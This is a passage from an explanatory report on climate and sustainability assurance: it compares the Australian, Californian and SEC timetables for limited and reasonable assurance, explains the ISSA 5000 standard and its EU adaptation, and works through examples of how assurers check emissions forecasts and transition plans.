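| Disclosure | First year | Second and third years | From the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Limited | Limited | Reasonable |
| Which climate risks and opportunities the company faces | Limited | Limited | Reasonable |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Limited | Limited | Reasonable |
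| Scope 3 emissions | None | Limited | Reasonable |
| Scenario analysis, transition plans, targets, risk management | None | Limited | Reasonable |

Suppose the cement maker is in the first group and its financial year starts in January. It gets the first-year treatment twice, for 2025 and 2026. Its auditor gives limited assurance on the whole report for 2027 and 2028, and reasonable assurance from 2029. The Act alone would not require reasonable assurance until its 2031 financial year, so the AUASB's timetable brings it forward by two years.

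Assurers must also check some claims that there is nothing to report. If a company states that it has no material climate risks, the assurer must review that statement from the first year. In later years, if a company does not plan to disclose a transition plan, the assurer first checks whether it has one.

Australia's assurance requirement covers only climate disclosures, but it includes every kind of statement within them. From the fourth year, assurers must give reasonable assurance even on scenario analysis and transition plans, the sort of forward-looking material that made EU legislators hesitate in 2022.

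The first reports cover calendar year 2025. By 6 May 2026, 34 listed and 225 unlisted companies had lodged reports, 259 in total, according to the Australian companies regulator (ASIC, 2026). *Board insights Australia's first mandatory climate disclosures*, from the company directors' institute (AICD), reports that all the listed companies received clean limited-assurance conclusions. This matches the CSRD's first year but is weaker evidence, because listed companies supplied only about 13% of the reports and the assurers did not have to look at transition plans or scenario analysis.

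ASIC still found problems. Mondaq's *ASIC’s Early Insights From The First Wave Of Sustainability Reports* lists disclaimers telling users not to rely on the report, unexplained judgements, and poorly marked voluntary information. Some companies had already disclosed, for instance to the stock exchange, that extreme weather had affected their assets or operations, but their climate reports did not mention similar risks to the business. The identification of climate risks was one of the few things assurers had to review in the first year. The companies may have had good reasons to consider these risks immaterial, or the assurers may not have compared the reports with the companies' earlier announcements, which would have taken little effort.

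The Australian government was already reconsidering reasonable assurance in August 2026. The Australian Treasury (2026) ran a consultation until 5 October on lowering the cost of the regime. The law firm HWL Ebsworth describes three options for assurance:

- keep limited assurance permanently
- delay reasonable assurance until 2035
- require reasonable assurance only for "mature" metrics, such as Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and keep limited assurance for Scope 3

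Accounting Times' *Treasury considers easing climate reporting requirements* quotes the Treasury as arguing that permanent limited assurance would better fit "current market capability and data maturity". That describes the first year reasonably well, but the Treasury is deciding what to require in 2030, and companies and assurers have had one reporting season to improve. Permanent limited assurance would also remove one of their reasons to improve. The ten-year view behind the second option seems to fit the evidence better, though nobody has shown that 2035 is a better date than 2032.

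The government also wants fewer companies to report. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Small Just Got Bigger* (2026) explains that draft legislation would double two thresholds that make a private company "large", to A$100 million in revenue and A$50 million in assets, from July 2027. A company counts as large if it meets two of three tests, and the third, 100 employees, would stay the same. In October, the opposition Coalition proposed winding back parts of the regime, according to Dynamic Business' *Inside the fight over Australia’s climate disclosure rules*.

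### California

California's Senate Bill 253 applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The *SB 253 compliance roadmap* from Terrascope, which sells emissions software, gives the planned assurance levels. Companies need limited assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. They must report Scope 3 emissions from 2027, with limited assurance from 2030. The maximum penalty is $500,000 per reporting year.

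The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which writes the detailed rules, relaxed the requirements for the first year. CARB would accept the 2026 reports with or without assurance, although SB 253 requires assurance, according to Fenwick's *CARB posts supplemental guidance 2026 GHG reporting*. Companies that were neither collecting emissions data nor planning to in December 2024 could send an explanation on company letterhead instead of a report, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). CARB also withdrew its regulation in June to make changes, and moved the first deadline from 10 August to 10 November.

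CARB's staff have proposed requiring limited assurance on Scope 1 and 2 emissions in the next set of rules, which will apply from 2027. Those rules will also identify the assurance standards CARB recognises, but they will not cover 2030, as BDO's *California Rulemakers Provide Updates on Senate Bills (SB) 253 & 261* points out. Companies therefore know they will need reasonable assurance in 2030, but they do not yet know the detailed rules for obtaining it.

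In 2024, business groups challenged SB 253 and SB 261, which requires reports on climate-related financial risks. They argued, among other things, that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first emissions reports were due, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled on whether to block the laws while the case continues.

According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*, the court treated Scope 1 and 2 disclosures as commercial speech because they are closely connected to a company's own operations and dealings with investors. The state has more freedom to regulate commercial speech, so these requirements were likely to survive. Scope 3 disclosures concern what independent third parties do, so the court classed them as noncommercial speech and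 applied a much stricter test. It noted that companies may lack direct access to the data and have to use other people's estimates. The court blocked the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261.

The ruling is preliminary, and even the Scope 1 and 2 requirements remain at some risk. The appeals court told the lower court to decide whether the Scope 3 provisions can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If they can't, the challengers could argue that the whole law should be struck down, including its assurance requirements. For now, WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) advises that the ruling did not change the 10 November deadline.

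### The SEC climate rule

The SEC adopted its climate rule in March 2024. It would have required larger listed companies to disclose Scope 1 and 2 emissions if these were material to investors. The largest, broadly those with at least $700 million of shares held by outside investors, would have started reporting emissions for financial years beginning in 2026, with limited assurance from 2029 and reasonable assurance from 2033. Medium-sized companies would have needed limited assurance from 2031, without moving to reasonable assurance later.

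Under the SEC rule, the largest American companies would have had seven years between their first emissions report and reasonable assurance, compared with about four in California and three or four for Australia's first group.

The SEC's climate rule never took effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024 because of lawsuits and voted in March 2025 to stop defending it, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Status Report on Final Rule on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2025). But the SEC did not withdraw the rule, and it asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to decide the case anyway. A ruling that the SEC lacked authority to adopt the rule would presumably have made it harder for a future Commission to bring it back.

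In September 2025 the court refused and put the case on hold. It told the SEC either to defend the rule or to reconsider it through the normal process of publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The order, quoted in Mintz's *Eighth Circuit orders SEC to either defend climate disclosure regulation*, said that deciding the rule's fate was "the agency's responsibility".

On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule. Mondaq reports that the SEC received more than 19,000 comments, mostly form letters based on three templates, and was still reviewing them on 31 August. The rule therefore remained formally in place more than two years after its suspension, but no company had to follow it.

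### The three timetables compared

| | Australia | California | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The whole climate report, including plans and scenarios | Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, if material |
| Limited assurance | From 2025, on selected disclosures at first | Scope 1 and 2 from 2026; Scope 3 from 2030 | From 2029 for the largest companies |
| Reasonable assurance | From July 2028 for the first group; from July 2030 for all | Scope 1 and 2 from 2030 | From 2033, largest companies only |
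| Who can change the timetable | The AUASB before July 2030; Parliament after that | The state legislature; CARB in practice; courts can block it | The SEC, through a new rulemaking; courts can strike it down |
| Status | In force, but the Treasury has consulted on dropping or delaying reasonable assurance | Scope 1 and 2 in force, with assurance optional in 2026; Scope 3 blocked | Suspended since April 2024; rescission proposed |

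Dates for Australia and the SEC refer to the start of the financial year, and dates for California refer to the year the report is due.

### What it helps to have the second step in law

Australian companies will have to get reasonable assurance in 2030 unless the rules change. Under the original CSRD, EU companies would have stayed at limited assurance unless regulators took further action. Opponents have to win a decision to stop a step-up that is already enacted, but supporters have to win one if the step-up still depends on a feasibility finding or a new standard.

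To estimate how much this matters, let *r* be the chance that the government reopens the question before the step is due, and *s* the chance that it supports reasonable assurance if it does.

**chance that an enacted step goes ahead = 1 − r(1 − s)**

**chance that a step needing a later decision goes ahead = rs**

If both chances are 50%, an enacted step goes ahead 75% of the time, and one that still needs a decision goes ahead 25% of the time. The difference is always 1 − *r*, the chance that the government leaves the question alone. If the government is certain to reopen it, enacting the step early makes no difference in this model. That is roughly what happened in the EU, where the Omnibus reopened the whole directive. Australia's Treasury has now reopened the question too, so much of the benefit of enacting the step may already be gone.

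The model leaves out some advantages of an enacted step. Companies that have spent money preparing may resist its removal, and a government short of time may leave an existing law in place even after consulting on it. The model also doesn't account for some laws being easier to change than others. The SEC's second step had a date as firm as Australia's, but the SEC had written the rule itself and could suspend it without asking Congress.

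CARB cannot repeal the assurance requirements in SB 253, but it could decide not to enforce them in the first year. It may well do the same in 2030 if too few companies are ready. The timetable therefore depends on CARB's enforcement as well as on the statute.

### Does a narrow subject help?

California's narrower disclosure requirements seem to have fared better in court. The Ninth Circuit kept the disclosures that companies can largely measure for themselves and blocked the ones that depend on third parties or describe future risks. Australia's third option draws a similar line because the data for Scope 1 and 2 emissions are better. Although the court was applying the US Constitution and the finance ministry was worried about costs, both found Scope 1 and 2 emissions the easiest part to defend.

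The SEC rule is a counterexample. Its assurance requirement was the narrowest of the three, covering neither Scope 3 emissions nor forecasts, yet it was the only one that never started. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, most of the commissioners in office by 2025 thought the SEC had no authority to adopt the rule. Requiring less assurance would not have answered that objection. A narrow subject helps when someone is deciding which parts of a scheme to keep, but does little against an attempt to remove the whole scheme.

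Even the Californian evidence is indirect, because the court was considering what the state may make companies disclose, and the assurance requirement survived along with those disclosures. Nobody has yet tested in court whether California can make companies pay for reasonable assurance.

All this evidence is weak because the timetables are so new. No company has yet been legally required to obtain reasonable assurance under any of them. The first Australian companies will need it for financial years starting in July 2028, and the first Californian reports that need it are due in 2030. The European Commission proposed removing the EU's planned step to reasonable assurance after a little over two years, although that plan had also looked secure when it was this new. Australia's government began consulting on its own step about two years after the regime became law.

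## ISSA 5000, the international standard for sustainability assurance

Laws that require assurance usually leave the details of the work to a professional standard. ISSA 5000 is the IAASB's replacement for ISAE 3000 in sustainability work. It has 212 numbered paragraphs and about 600 explanatory ones.

### Why the IAASB wrote a single standard

The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2024), written by the board's staff, explains the choices behind the standard. In 2022 the board consulted securities regulators, audit supervisors, the European Commission and others, who wanted an international standard before countries developed incompatible ones. It set out to write one that every kind of assurer could use for any sustainability topic and reporting framework. It published a draft in August 2023 and received 143 responses. All 18 board members voted to approve the standard on 20 September 2024,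 according to the German standard-setter DRSC (2024).

The draft's one exception was for greenhouse gas statements on which the assurer gives a separate conclusion. The IAASB proposed keeping its existing standard, ISAE 3410, for those cases. Commenters found this confusing. Suppose the cement maker publishes its 1.2 million tonnes in a report that also covers water and safety. If the assurer gave one conclusion on the whole report, the draft would apply. If it gave a separate conclusion on the emissions, ISAE 3410 would apply, and the same figure could be checked differently because that standard takes a different approach to risk under limited assurance.

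The board removed the exception by making ISSA 5000 cover all sustainability information and agreeing to withdraw ISAE 3410 once the new standard takes effect. It also adopted ISAE 3410's approach to risk for limited assurance generally, so assurers now apply a method designed for emissions to information about wages and water too.

### Accepting the engagement

The assurer first decides whether to take the work. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) allows this only if the assurer expects to be independent, has people with the right skills and enough time, and has agreed the terms with the client. The criteria must also be suitable, and the company must have a reasonable basis for its disclosures. Fuel invoices and meter readings would give the cement maker a reasonable basis for its emissions figure. If it had adjusted last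 year's total by guesswork, the assurer would have grounds to decline.

If the client restricts the work so much that the assurer expects to disclaim a conclusion, the assurer must refuse the engagement unless the law requires it to accept. Before accepting an engagement, the assurer must also consider whether the company has a process for deciding what to report.

Some commenters thought this was too much to require before anyone had signed a contract. The IAASB replied that the assurer needs only preliminary knowledge at this stage, but it kept the requirement to "evaluate" the preconditions. A weaker verb, such as "consider", would have made the new standard less demanding than ISAE 3000.

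Assurers can usually presume that criteria set by law are suitable. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) applies this to the ESRS, which EFRAG drafts through a transparent process under the Commission's oversight. The assurer must still evaluate the company's *reporting policies*, the methods it chooses where the criteria leave room, to determine whether they are appropriate and consistent with the criteria and with industry practice. For example, the ESRS may require a Scope 3 figure, which the company chooses to estimate from its spending with each supplier.

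This gives an assurer some protection against loose rules, because the assurer can object to a poor method even if the ESRS don't prohibit it. But "appropriate" is vague enough that a client could easily disagree.

### The dispute over ethics and quality rules

The person leading the engagement needs training and practical experience in assurance, and must know enough about sustainability to take responsibility for the conclusion. The assurer must also follow the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which covers independence, and ISQM 1, the IAASB's standard on how a firm manages the quality of its work. Both come from accountancy, but an engineering or certification firm may use other rules if they are "at least as demanding".

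Commenters strongly supported this principle but doubted it would work in practice. Some questioned whether non-accountants had any equivalent rules. Others expected people to judge equivalence inconsistently, and some wanted the IAASB to require everyone to follow the IESBA Code and ISQM 1. They also wanted assurance reports to name the ethical rules the assurer had followed, because the draft only required reports to state which jurisdiction the rules came from.

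The board refused to make the accountants' rules compulsory because doing so would have defeated its aim of writing a standard for all assurers, and because some countries have not adopted those rules even for auditors of financial statements. The second reason is particularly persuasive, since the board would have been requiring engineers to meet a condition that some accountants do not meet.

The board also considered letting each firm decide whether its own rules were equivalent, but feared that firms would apply the test inconsistently. The final standard leaves the decision to an "appropriate authority", such as a regulator, a national standard-setter or an officially recognised accreditation body. The alternative rules must cover the same matters and achieve the same aims as the accountants' rules, but need not match them line by line.

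In practice, this leaves the dispute to each country. Suppose an engineering firm with expertise in cement plants wants to use ISSA 5000 in a country where no authority has considered its quality system. It can adopt ISQM 1, or do the work without claiming to have followed ISSA 5000. An accounting firm already using ISQM 1 avoids this problem, although it still needs an engagement leader who understands sustainability.

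The bodies that accredit carbon-market verifiers could be suitable authorities, but they would first have to compare the verifiers' rules with the accountants'. If nobody makes these decisions, financial auditors will probably keep nearly all the work, as they have under the CSRD.

### Materiality for numbers and for narrative

The word "materiality" caused confusion because companies use it for choosing which topics to report, while assurers use it for deciding which errors matter. The IAASB therefore calls the company's process for choosing topics "the process to identify sustainability information to be reported". The assurer must understand that process and use what it learns to judge where the report might be wrong.

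For its own work, the assurer must *determine* materiality for each quantitative disclosure by setting an amount. For qualitative disclosures, it must *consider* materiality and document the factors that would make an error important. The board had heard that it was impracticable to set a threshold for text or a single threshold for the whole report.

Suppose the assurer decides that an error of 60,000 tonnes, or 5%, would matter to users of the cement maker's emissions figure. The company has two works. If the assurer looked only for errors of at least 60,000 tonnes at each, it could miss errors of 50,000 at both, leaving the total wrong by 100,000. Assurers therefore plan their checks around a lower amount, called *performance materiality*. If this were 30,000 tonnes at each works, two undetected errors just below that level would add up to slightly less than 60,000.

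The assurer must revise its materiality threshold if it learns something that would have led it to set a different one at the start. For instance, it might discover that the interest on a bank loan rises if the company's emissions exceed 1.25 million tonnes. An error of just over 50,000 tonnes could then hide a higher interest bill, so a threshold of 60,000 tonnes would be too high.

An assurer cannot add up errors in text this way. It has to judge the combined effect of a 3% error in emissions and a misleading sentence about the river, and another competent assurer might judge it differently. Documentation helps a reviewer follow the reasoning, but readers of the report don't see that documentation.

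Many commenters also asked for a specific requirement on double materiality. The board agreed that if the reporting rules use both the financial and impact perspectives, the assurer must apply both when deciding which errors matter.

### Where limited and reasonable assurance diverge

Limited and reasonable assurance share most of the requirements described so far. The standard marks requirements that apply only to limited assurance with an L and those that apply only to reasonable assurance with an R. The main differences begin with risk assessment.

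In a limited assurance engagement, the assurer identifies and assesses the risks of material misstatement for each disclosure. In a reasonable assurance engagement, it does so for each *assertion* within the disclosure, meaning each claim that the company makes, openly or by implication, when it publishes the information. The cement maker's emissions total contains at least three:

| Assertion | How it might be wrong | A possible check |
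|---|---|---|
| The total is complete | The company left out a works it bought in June | Compare the list of sites with the financial accounts |
| The calculation is accurate | The company used the wrong carbon content for its coal | Repeat the laboratory analysis |
| The figure belongs to this year | The company counted December's fuel in January | Trace deliveries around the year end |

Under limited assurance, the assurer asks how likely the total is to be materially wrong and why. It may decide that the new works is the main risk and concentrate on it. Under reasonable assurance, it assesses the three risks separately and plans its checks accordingly, so strong evidence about the coal would not make up for weak evidence about whether a works is missing.

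For limited assurance, the draft required the assurer only to identify disclosures where material misstatements were "likely to arise". Most commenters wanted an explicit assessment of the risks, but they disagreed about whether it should be made for individual assertions. The board required it at the disclosure level, as in ISAE 3410. The board also hoped this would make a later move to reasonable assurance easier, which matters less in the EU now that the EU has dropped its planned move.

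Board members disagreed about how many disclosures the assurer should treat this way. Some argued that a company reports only what it considers material, so the assurer should treat every disclosure as material and respond to the risks in each. Others wanted the assurer to be free to group disclosures differently from the company. The final standard allows this, provided the grouping is logical and takes account of users' needs.

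The first approach could have made limited assurance very expensive under the ESRS, which have about 1,200 possible items of information. But an assurer that groups twenty water figures together might overlook one with an unusual risk.

The new risk assessment only partly helps teams like the Dutch ones that struggled to decide how much checking to do. It gives them a documented reason to check some disclosures more than others, but the standard still leaves the amount of checking to professional judgment.

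After assessing the risks, the assurer tests controls, examines individual records, or compares figures with what it expects. Companies with many subsidiaries have an extra risk of errors when they add the figures together. One subsidiary might report in short tons, for example, and another in metric tonnes. The assurer must respond to this risk in both limited and reasonable assurance, under separate requirements marked L and R.

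Commenters disagreed about whether the draft's general principles were enough for such groups. Some pointed out that many of the first companies to report in the EU would be groups. The IAASB added some specific requirements but left materiality across a group to separate guidance.

### Using experts and other assurers

An assurer seldom has all the necessary knowledge. The standard classifies outside help partly by how much control the assurer has over the work.

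| Who does the work | Example | What the assurer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A *component practitioner*, a firm in whose work the assurer can be sufficiently involved | An affiliated firm checks the cement maker's works in Brazil | Direct, supervise and review the work, because these people are part of its team |
| *Another practitioner*, a firm working on a separate engagement in which the assurer cannot be sufficiently involved | A different firm has already checked a supplier's emissions | Follow the ethical rules on using such work and decide whether it provides adequate evidence |
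| A *practitioner's expert*, who specialises in something other than assurance | A hydrologist assesses the effect on the river | Evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, and then the work itself |

The assurer cannot use an outside hydrologist's work unless it can establish that the hydrologist is competent and objective. The IAASB thought this was implicit in the requirements and did not state it separately. Even with a good hydrologist, the engagement leader needs to understand enough to take responsibility for the conclusion.

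Suppliers are harder to deal with because a large one might have 200 customers who all need its emissions data, and the customers' assurers cannot realistically all visit the same factory. ISSA 5000 therefore allows a "one-to-many" report, in which one assurer checks the supplier and the customers' assurers all use the results. Each customer's assurer still has to decide whether the report gives it enough evidence.

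This could reduce the reliance on unverified third-party data that troubled some assurers of the first CSRD statements. But the board wrote the rule for a market that might develop, and suppliers would have to pay for reports that mainly benefit their customers.

### Errors and the final report

The assurer keeps a record of the errors it finds and considers the uncorrected ones individually and together. It also looks at the *other information* published alongside the sustainability report, which can include the audited financial statements. If the financial statements list three cement works and the emissions report covers two, the assurer would ask why one is missing.

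If the assurer cannot get enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would not be sufficient, it may withdraw, where the law permits, instead of disclaiming a conclusion.

A limited-assurance report must still summarise the work done. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Supplemental Guidance* (2025), which contains the model reports quoted earlier, shows where this summary goes and roughly what it covers, but gives no sample wording because the board worried that assurers would copy it. The standard warnings in the Dutch reports for 2024 justify that caution.

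### Effective date and adoption

ISSA 5000 takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and for information reported as at a specific date on or after that day. Assurers may use it earlier. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the standard will normally first apply to the report for 2027, published in 2028.

The IAASB cannot make the standard compulsory, so these dates matter only where a country adopts it or an assurer chooses to follow it. Malaysia's accountancy institute approved it in March 2025 with the same effective date. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) proposed a voluntary version that both accountants and other assurers could use. The FRC said in its announcement (2025) that it wanted to stay in line with the international text to avoid extra burdens on firms that work in several countries. It published the final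 version in November 2025 (FRC, *ISSA (UK) 5000 Consultation*, 2025). The UK standard remains voluntary and takes effect in mid-December 2026 (Mondaq, *Corporate Update Bulletin*, 2026).

Linklaters' *Sustainability assurance ISSA 500 is published* reports that Spain's securities and audit authorities recommended taking ISSA 5000 into account, alongside the CEAOB's interim guidelines, until Spain had its own standard. The UK made ISSA 5000 voluntary. Regulators in both countries find the standard acceptable, but neither country requires it, and there is little experience of using it.

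### The EU's version

The Commission planned from the start to base its limited-assurance standard on ISSA 5000. In early 2024 it asked the CEAOB, the committee of EU audit supervisors, to advise it by May 2025 on what to add to or remove from the international standard, according to ECIIA's *European Commission* (2024).

The Omnibus proposal interrupted this work, and the Commission instead asked the CEAOB to help with targeted guidelines, as Accountancy Europe's *Letter to CEAOB on sustainability assurance guidelines and standards* (2025) explains. The guidelines were meant to clarify the "necessary procedures" for limited assurance. In the letter, Accountancy Europe argued for alignment with ISSA 5000, partly to reduce burdens on firms working across borders. It also pointed out that ISSA 5000 sets principles and leaves assurers to design procedures for each company's risks.

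A fixed list of procedures would help companies that complain about excessive requests, and might reduce the variation that the Dutch authority found. But it could easily require pointless checks at one company and miss the main risk at another. An explicit risk assessment followed by a few minimum checks for common figures, such as Scope 1 emissions, might be a reasonable compromise.

Once legislators had agreed to restore a deadline for the standard, the Commission returned to its original plan. It asked the CEAOB to advise it by 30 September 2026, according to Accountancy Europe's *Audit policy update* (2026). The CEAOB could recommend removing parts of ISSA 5000 that do not apply in the EU or conflict with EU law. The requirements for reasonable assurance are obvious candidates for removal, but companies that buy reasonable assurance voluntarily would then need another standard.

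The Commission also named four subjects for possible additions. Comparing ISSA 5000 with the CSRD suggests why it chose them.

| Subject | What ISSA 5000 provides | What the EU needs |
|---|---|---|
| Double materiality | The assurer applies both perspectives and must understand how the company decides what to report | A conclusion on the company's process as well |
| Fair presentation | Definitions for two kinds of reporting framework, one requiring fair presentation and one only compliance | A common answer on which kind of conclusion assurers should give under the ESRS |
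| EU Taxonomy | General requirements that apply to any topic | A conclusion on specific EU disclosures |
| Digital tagging | General requirements on sustainability information | A conclusion on whether the company tagged the statement correctly |

The IAASB had discussed closing the first gap by adding a requirement for cases where the law demands a conclusion on the company's process, but decided that reporting frameworks differ too much for such a requirement to belong in a global standard. It treats these conclusions as separate reporting responsibilities. The standard therefore leaves out one of the main things assurers must check under the EU's CSRD.

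The choice between fair presentation and compliance could also change the result. Suppose the rules require the cement maker to disclose its annual water use, and it reports the correct figure, but it takes nearly all the water in August, when the farmers need it most. The disclosure might pass under a compliance framework because it meets the requirement. Under a fair-presentation framework, the company may have to add information that the rules do not specifically require, so the assurer would have to consider whether readers needed to know when the water was taken. Most Dutch assurers avoided this question in 2024 by referring only to compliance.

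The Commission opened a consultation on draft standards on 12 November 2026, and companies, assurers, investors and others can respond until 18 January 2027. The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* reports that the draft uses the CEAOB's advice, and that the Commission wants views on the committee's proposed adjustments to the international standard. According to the Commission's *Targeted consultation on limited assurance standard*, the purpose is to gather evidence for the delegated act, a law that the Commission adopts under powers that Parliament and the Council give it.

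The European Commission says that limited assurance keeps the burden on companies proportionate while preserving independent scrutiny (Sustainability Online, *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards*, 2026). The four possible additions would mostly add work beyond what ISSA 5000 alone requires. But assurers already have to give several of these conclusions under the CSRD, so a common method might still cost companies less than the current mix of national practices.

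The consultation closes a little over five months before the Commission's deadline of 1 July 2027. By that date, companies reporting for the first time on calendar year 2027 will be halfway through the year. Assurers who start on clients' materiality assessments early, as some Dutch teams did for the first CSRD statements, will do so before the standard is final and may need to repeat some of the work.

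## How assurers handle forecasts, targets and materiality judgements

An assurer signs its assurance report before anyone knows whether the company's forecasts will come true, but it can check how the company made them and whether the company's report describes them fairly. Offset validators do much the same when they assess a baseline. However, a sustainability assurer usually gives one conclusion on a whole report, which may include both a scenario for 2040 and last year's gas consumption.

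### What ISSA 5000 requires for forecasts

Auditors usually call a prediction a *forecast* if it is based on the company's best estimate of what will happen, and a *projection* if it is based on hypothetical assumptions, such as a carbon price of €200. ISSA 5000 covers both, along with plans and targets, and applies the same requirements to them as to estimates of past quantities, such as last year's Scope 3 emissions.

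At either level of assurance, the assurer must find out how the company chose its methods, assumptions and data, and evaluate whether it applied the reporting rules properly. In a limited engagement, the assurer must also evaluate whether the methods are appropriate and consistently applied, and whether any changes since the previous year make sense. The standard does not separately require the assurer to test the assumptions and data, but the assurer may choose to.

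In a reasonable assurance engagement, the assurer must do at least one of the following:

- test how the company developed the figure, including its method, assumptions and data
- develop its own estimate or range and compare the company's figure with it
- use evidence from events that happen before it signs the report

An assurer can use later events to check an estimate of last December's fuel use, because the invoice arrives in January. Such events seldom provide much evidence about 2030, so the assurer will mostly rely on the first two options for long-term plans.

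The explanatory text published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants suggests how an assurer might test an assumption. The assurer can ask whether the company uses the same assumption elsewhere in its business, and which alternatives it rejected and why. If the forecast depends on management doing something, the assurer can look for evidence, such as board minutes, that management intends to do it and is able to. The assurer must also ask management to confirm in writing that it considers its significant assumptions appropriate, but cannot rely on that confirmation alone.

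Assumptions that look reasonable individually can still produce a biased forecast. If a company multiplies five factors and each is 5% too favourable, the result is about 28% too favourable (1.05⁵ = 1.276), even though an assurer might accept each factor. ISSA 5000 therefore requires assurers, in both limited and reasonable assurance, to consider whether management's judgements show signs of bias even when each one is defensible.

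Uncertainty doesn't excuse poor work by the company. Nobody knows how much rain will fall on a factory in 2040, so a wide range of estimates may be acceptable if the company explains the uncertainty. But if the range is wide because the company used an old flood map when a better one was available, the assurer may have found a misstatement.

The assurer does not have to gather evidence or give a conclusion on whether the company will achieve its strategies and targets. The assurance report must describe any significant inherent limitations in a separate section. For a forecast, the suggested wording is that actual results will probably differ from it, perhaps materially, because events often don't go as planned. For a transition plan or scenario, the wording includes a statement that some assumptions are hypothetical and a caution against using the information for other purposes.

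### ISAE 3400 and its two conclusions

Accountants examined forecasts long before sustainability reports became common. A company selling shares might publish a profit forecast and hire an accountant to examine it. The international standard for this work is ISAE 3400, which the IAASB (2021) still included in its handbook.

BDO's *Examination of Prospective Financial Information* explains that evidence for a forecast's assumptions is usually about the future and therefore speculative. ISAE 3400 therefore splits the conclusion in two. An accounting blog's *Engagements to examine and report on prospective financial information* (2023) reproduces the model wording, in which the accountant first states that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the assumptions "do not provide a reasonable basis for the forecast". The accountant then gives a positive opinion that the company properly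 prepared the forecast from those assumptions.

Suppose a drinks company forecasts a profit of €2 million from selling a million bottles at a profit of €2 each. The accountant can be quite sure that the multiplication is right and that the forecast includes the costs it should, but much less sure that the company will sell a million bottles. Giving a separate conclusion on each lets the reader see which part has the weaker support.

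ISSA 5000 allows an assurer to give a single positive opinion on an entire sustainability report, forecasts included, because the opinion concerns whether the company followed the reporting rules. Australia's treatment of forward-looking information can look inconsistent. The AUASB permits only limited assurance on the assumptions behind a financial forecast, but its climate timetable will require reasonable assurance on transition plans and scenario analysis from a company's fourth year of reporting.

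These rules don't strictly contradict each other, because the two conclusions answer different questions. But an investor could easily think that a climate scenario for 2040 had passed a stricter test than next year's profit forecast.

The older format seems better for readers, at least when a report contains one or two important forecasts. It would be cumbersome for a sustainability report with dozens of estimates. ISSA 5000 lets assurers give different levels of assurance on clearly identified parts of a report, so an assurer could treat the main targets separately without waiting for a new standard.

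### A plan to halve emissions

A hypothetical glass maker emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from its furnaces and the electricity it buys. It plans to cut this to 50,000 tonnes in 2030. Its assurer will sign a reasonable assurance report in spring 2027.

| Source of the cut | Tonnes | What the assurer can check | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts for wind power | 20,000 | Quantities, dates, cancellation terms, the emissions calculation | Whether the supplier will deliver for the whole period |
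| A new furnace awaiting board approval | 15,000 | Engineering study, supplier's quote, budget, board papers | Whether the board will approve it and the builders will finish on time |
| Technology not yet chosen | 15,000 | Whether the company discloses this, and where the figure came from | Whether a suitable technology will exist at a price the company can pay |

The contracts cover 50,000 megawatt-hours a year, replacing electricity that causes 0.4 tonnes of emissions per megawatt-hour, so the calculated reduction of 20,000 tonnes is right. But if one contract, for 10,000 megawatt-hours, ends in December 2029, then 4,000 of those tonnes depend on a renewal that nobody has signed, and the company should not describe them as secured.

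The assurer needs more judgement to assess **the furnace**. It can read the board papers to see whether the directors seriously intend to build it, and compare its cost with the company's budget. It can also check the dates. If the board decides in September 2027 and construction takes three years, the furnace will run for only the last three months of 2030 and save about 3,750 tonnes that year instead of 15,000. The company could redefine its target as an annual rate reached by the end of 2030, but it would have to explain that definition to readers.

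The unchosen technology has no supplier, price or design for the assurer to examine. The 15,000 tonnes may simply be what was left after the company added up its other measures. That isn't necessarily a misstatement, because a company can set a target before it knows how to reach it, and many do. But saying that the company "has identified measures" for the full 50,000 tonnes would be misleading, and the assurer should ask for different wording.

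Some of the most useful checks concern the plan as a whole. The glass maker's calculation assumes constant production. If the budget it gave its bank assumes that production will grow by 10%, and emissions grow in proportion, the company would emit 110,000 tonnes without the planned cuts and 60,000 with them. The assurer can find this inconsistency by comparing two of the company's own documents, without predicting anything.

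Assurers don't conclude on whether a plan will succeed, but its feasibility still matters to their work. For reasonable assurance, they may consider whether the plan is clearly unrealistic, though a plan that isn't clearly unrealistic can still be unlikely to succeed. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text also treats a misstatement as more likely to be material if the evidence suggests that a commitment relies on unproven technology or on money the company probably can't raise.

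Suppose the company corrects the errors above, by extending the contract, bringing forward the board's decision and using the same production figures throughout. Suppose also that the contracts have a 95% chance of delivering their full cut, the furnace 70% and the unchosen technology 30%. If these chances are independent and the company has no other way to cut emissions:

**chance of meeting the target = 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.30 ≈ 20%**

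**expected cut = 19,000 + 10,500 + 4,500 = 34,000 tonnes**

On average, the company would emit 66,000 tonnes in 2030. The assurer could still give a clean conclusion if the company followed the reporting rules, had a reasonable basis for its plan and disclosed that part of the plan had no technology to support it. An assurer that refused because it thought 20% was too low would be giving its own forecast, which the reporting rules don't require and readers have no particular reason to trust.

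The assurer would have good grounds for a qualified or adverse conclusion if the board had already rejected the furnace or had never adopted the target. The same would be true if the company had counted a saving twice or left out information about the plan that the ESRS require.

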